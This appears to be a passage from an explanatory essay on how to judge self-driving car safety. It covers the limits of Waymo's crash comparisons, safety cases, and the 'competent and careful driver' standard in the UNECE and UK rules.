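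Crash statistics also leave out near misses. Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touched its car, to match the way police data count vehicles. If a Waymo car cuts in and forces another driver off the road without contact, the comparison omits that crash. It also leaves out freeways, so the closed-lane recalls do not affect it.

Defenders of the record can answer that rare, minor faults should not delay cars that prevent many injuries. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study, which found that deploying slightly safer cars early prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. A company can also look for weak spots by breaking its record down by crash type. Waymo's injury crashes fell by 96% at junctions, but those involving a rear-end collision fell by only 48%.

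Such a breakdown helps only with crash types that someone has defined and that happen often enough to count. Teoh and colleagues found three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, but the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69, so the cars could have been much safer or much more dangerous for cyclists than human drivers. Waymo's later figures are far more encouraging, with nine cyclist injury crashes against a benchmark of 65, but obtaining them took many more miles on public roads.

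The record also combines many software releases. Millions of good miles with earlier software could not have shown how the update behind the school-bus recall would behave. Waymo acknowledges that its crash comparison is retrospective. Before each release, it relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

Even a perfect driving record could not replace a safety cost. A planner has to compare trajectories several times a second, and a fleet's crash rate does not show which is safer. Developers can still use the record to check whether their costs, rules and tests have worked.

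### The competent and careful driver

Regulators have tried to avoid both a complete list and sole reliance on crash statistics. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The January draft required a system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

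Manufacturers do most of the work. UN News (2026) reports that they must have their safety management audited, show that their simulators are credible and keep monitoring their cars after deployment. At a meeting recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely on these measures and the safety case more than on pass-or-fail tests.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard. It requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

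Teoh and colleagues stress that crashing less often than people does not by itself make a car "safe". In simulation, Waymo compares its system with an unimpaired, attentive driver, a stricter benchmark than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for unimpaired, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

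Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol played a part in 41% of American fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. As a rough adjustment, we can add these shares and remove 53.5% of the serious crashes from Waymo's benchmark while keeping all the miles. Waymo's reduction in serious crashes then falls from 95% to about 89%. The shares may overlap and may differ for non-fatal crashes, but Waymo's advantage does not seem to depend on comparison with drunk drivers.

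The standard also applies to conduct that causes no crash. A competent and careful driver stops for a school bus every time, so a car that repeatedly drives past one fails the standard even if it drives well on average. It is harder to say whether such a driver would pass a cyclist with 1 metre to spare or wait 6 seconds, because that depends on the road and the speed. An assessor would need either a written rule or the judgement of people who have watched the scene.
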